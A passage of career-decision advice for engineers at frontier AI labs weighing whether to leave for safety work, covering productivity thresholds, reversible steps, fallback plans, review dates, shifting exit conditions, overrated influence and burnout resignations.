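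By this estimate, the pretraining engineer only needs to be about a third as productive as a typical outside researcher for leaving to be the better choice. If she enjoys the work during the two-week test and gets decent comments on it, that is enough evidence that she meets this threshold. The billing engineer would need to be more than twice as productive as a typical researcher, which a two-week test can't show. He would do better to spend the time looking for a group with no other good applicants.

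If she would learn about as much from either of two steps, she should take the one that is easier to undo. She can usually come back from a transfer or a leave of absence. If she resigns quietly, she can still speak publicly later, but she can't take back a public accusation. She may also be unable to undo an agreement she signed to get exit pay. This rule doesn't always favor staying, because even if she leaves six months later, nobody can reverse a training run she helped with in the meantime.

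Todd's book on careers recommends a plan A, some nearby alternatives as plan B, and a plan Z in case everything goes wrong. Plan Z might be eight months of savings, a friend's spare room and an ordinary software job. Todd told SuperDataScience that people often find the worst case less frightening once they have described it in detail. If the worst case still looks terrible, the engineer should spend a few months improving it before she takes the risk.

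Finally, she needs a review date. Every six months is reasonable for someone who thinks powerful AI could arrive by 2029, but the date shouldn't fall just before a bonus is due or a large block of shares vests. On that day she updates the inputs, checks the conditions and tells one outside person what she has decided. Until then, she can leave the question alone unless a condition is met. 80,000 Hours lists stress as a downside of lab jobs, especially the stress of having to keep assessing whether the work is harmful, and a fixed date limits how often she has to do that.

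### How decisions go wrong

An engineer can weaken his conditions for leaving through a series of changes that each sound reasonable. Suppose he writes in January that he will leave if the lab releases a major model before outside evaluators finish testing it. In June the lab does so, but the evaluators have seen an early version, so he changes "finish" to "begin". In October they haven't begun, and he decides that what matters is whether the lab is more careful than its rivals. A friend with a copy of the January version could point out that he has excused what he said he would leave over.

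Sometimes a condition is badly written, or people learn things that should change their minds. He can allow for this by letting any change take effect only after the next review, so that the old condition still applies to whatever prompted him to rewrite it.

People deciding whether to stay at a lab can overrate their influence there. Suppose a team leader remembers two launches that the lab delayed after she objected, and concludes that the company needs her. She doesn't know that the security team had already asked for both delays. The commenter who suggested yellow and red lines suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true on average. She can check by asking a colleague from another team which decisions would have been different without her. If the colleague can't name one, she should stop counting her influence as a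 reason to stay.

People who leave can overrate their influence too, as when an engineer expects her resignation letter to stop a training run even though a dozen earlier letters didn't.

**Leaving in exhaustion with no plan.** After months of 70-hour weeks and a frightening incident, an engineer resigns two weeks before a large block of his shares would have vested. He hasn't spoken to any outside group. He sleeps for most of the first month, then applies to three safety groups, but none will hire before the autumn. As his savings run down, he accepts an offer from another frontier lab. His resignation deprives the industry of a few months of his work without helping safety research.

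He could have taken sick leave or a holiday first and decided after he had rested. If he still had to leave for his health, that would be reason enough, but he would need to look for the next job more patiently. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tells people that two extra months of searching are worth it for a job that pays 10 percent more and lasts two years. The same arithmetic applies to a job that does 10 percent more good, as long as the person can afford the two months.

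**Using a different date for each option.** An engineer says it is too late to retrain because powerful AI will arrive in 2028. He also says he has to stay until his last shares vest in late 2028, so that he can fund safety research in 2029. If he is right about 2028, the money will come too late to help, and if he is wrong, he has time to retrain. He should use the same probabilities for the arrival date when judging both options.
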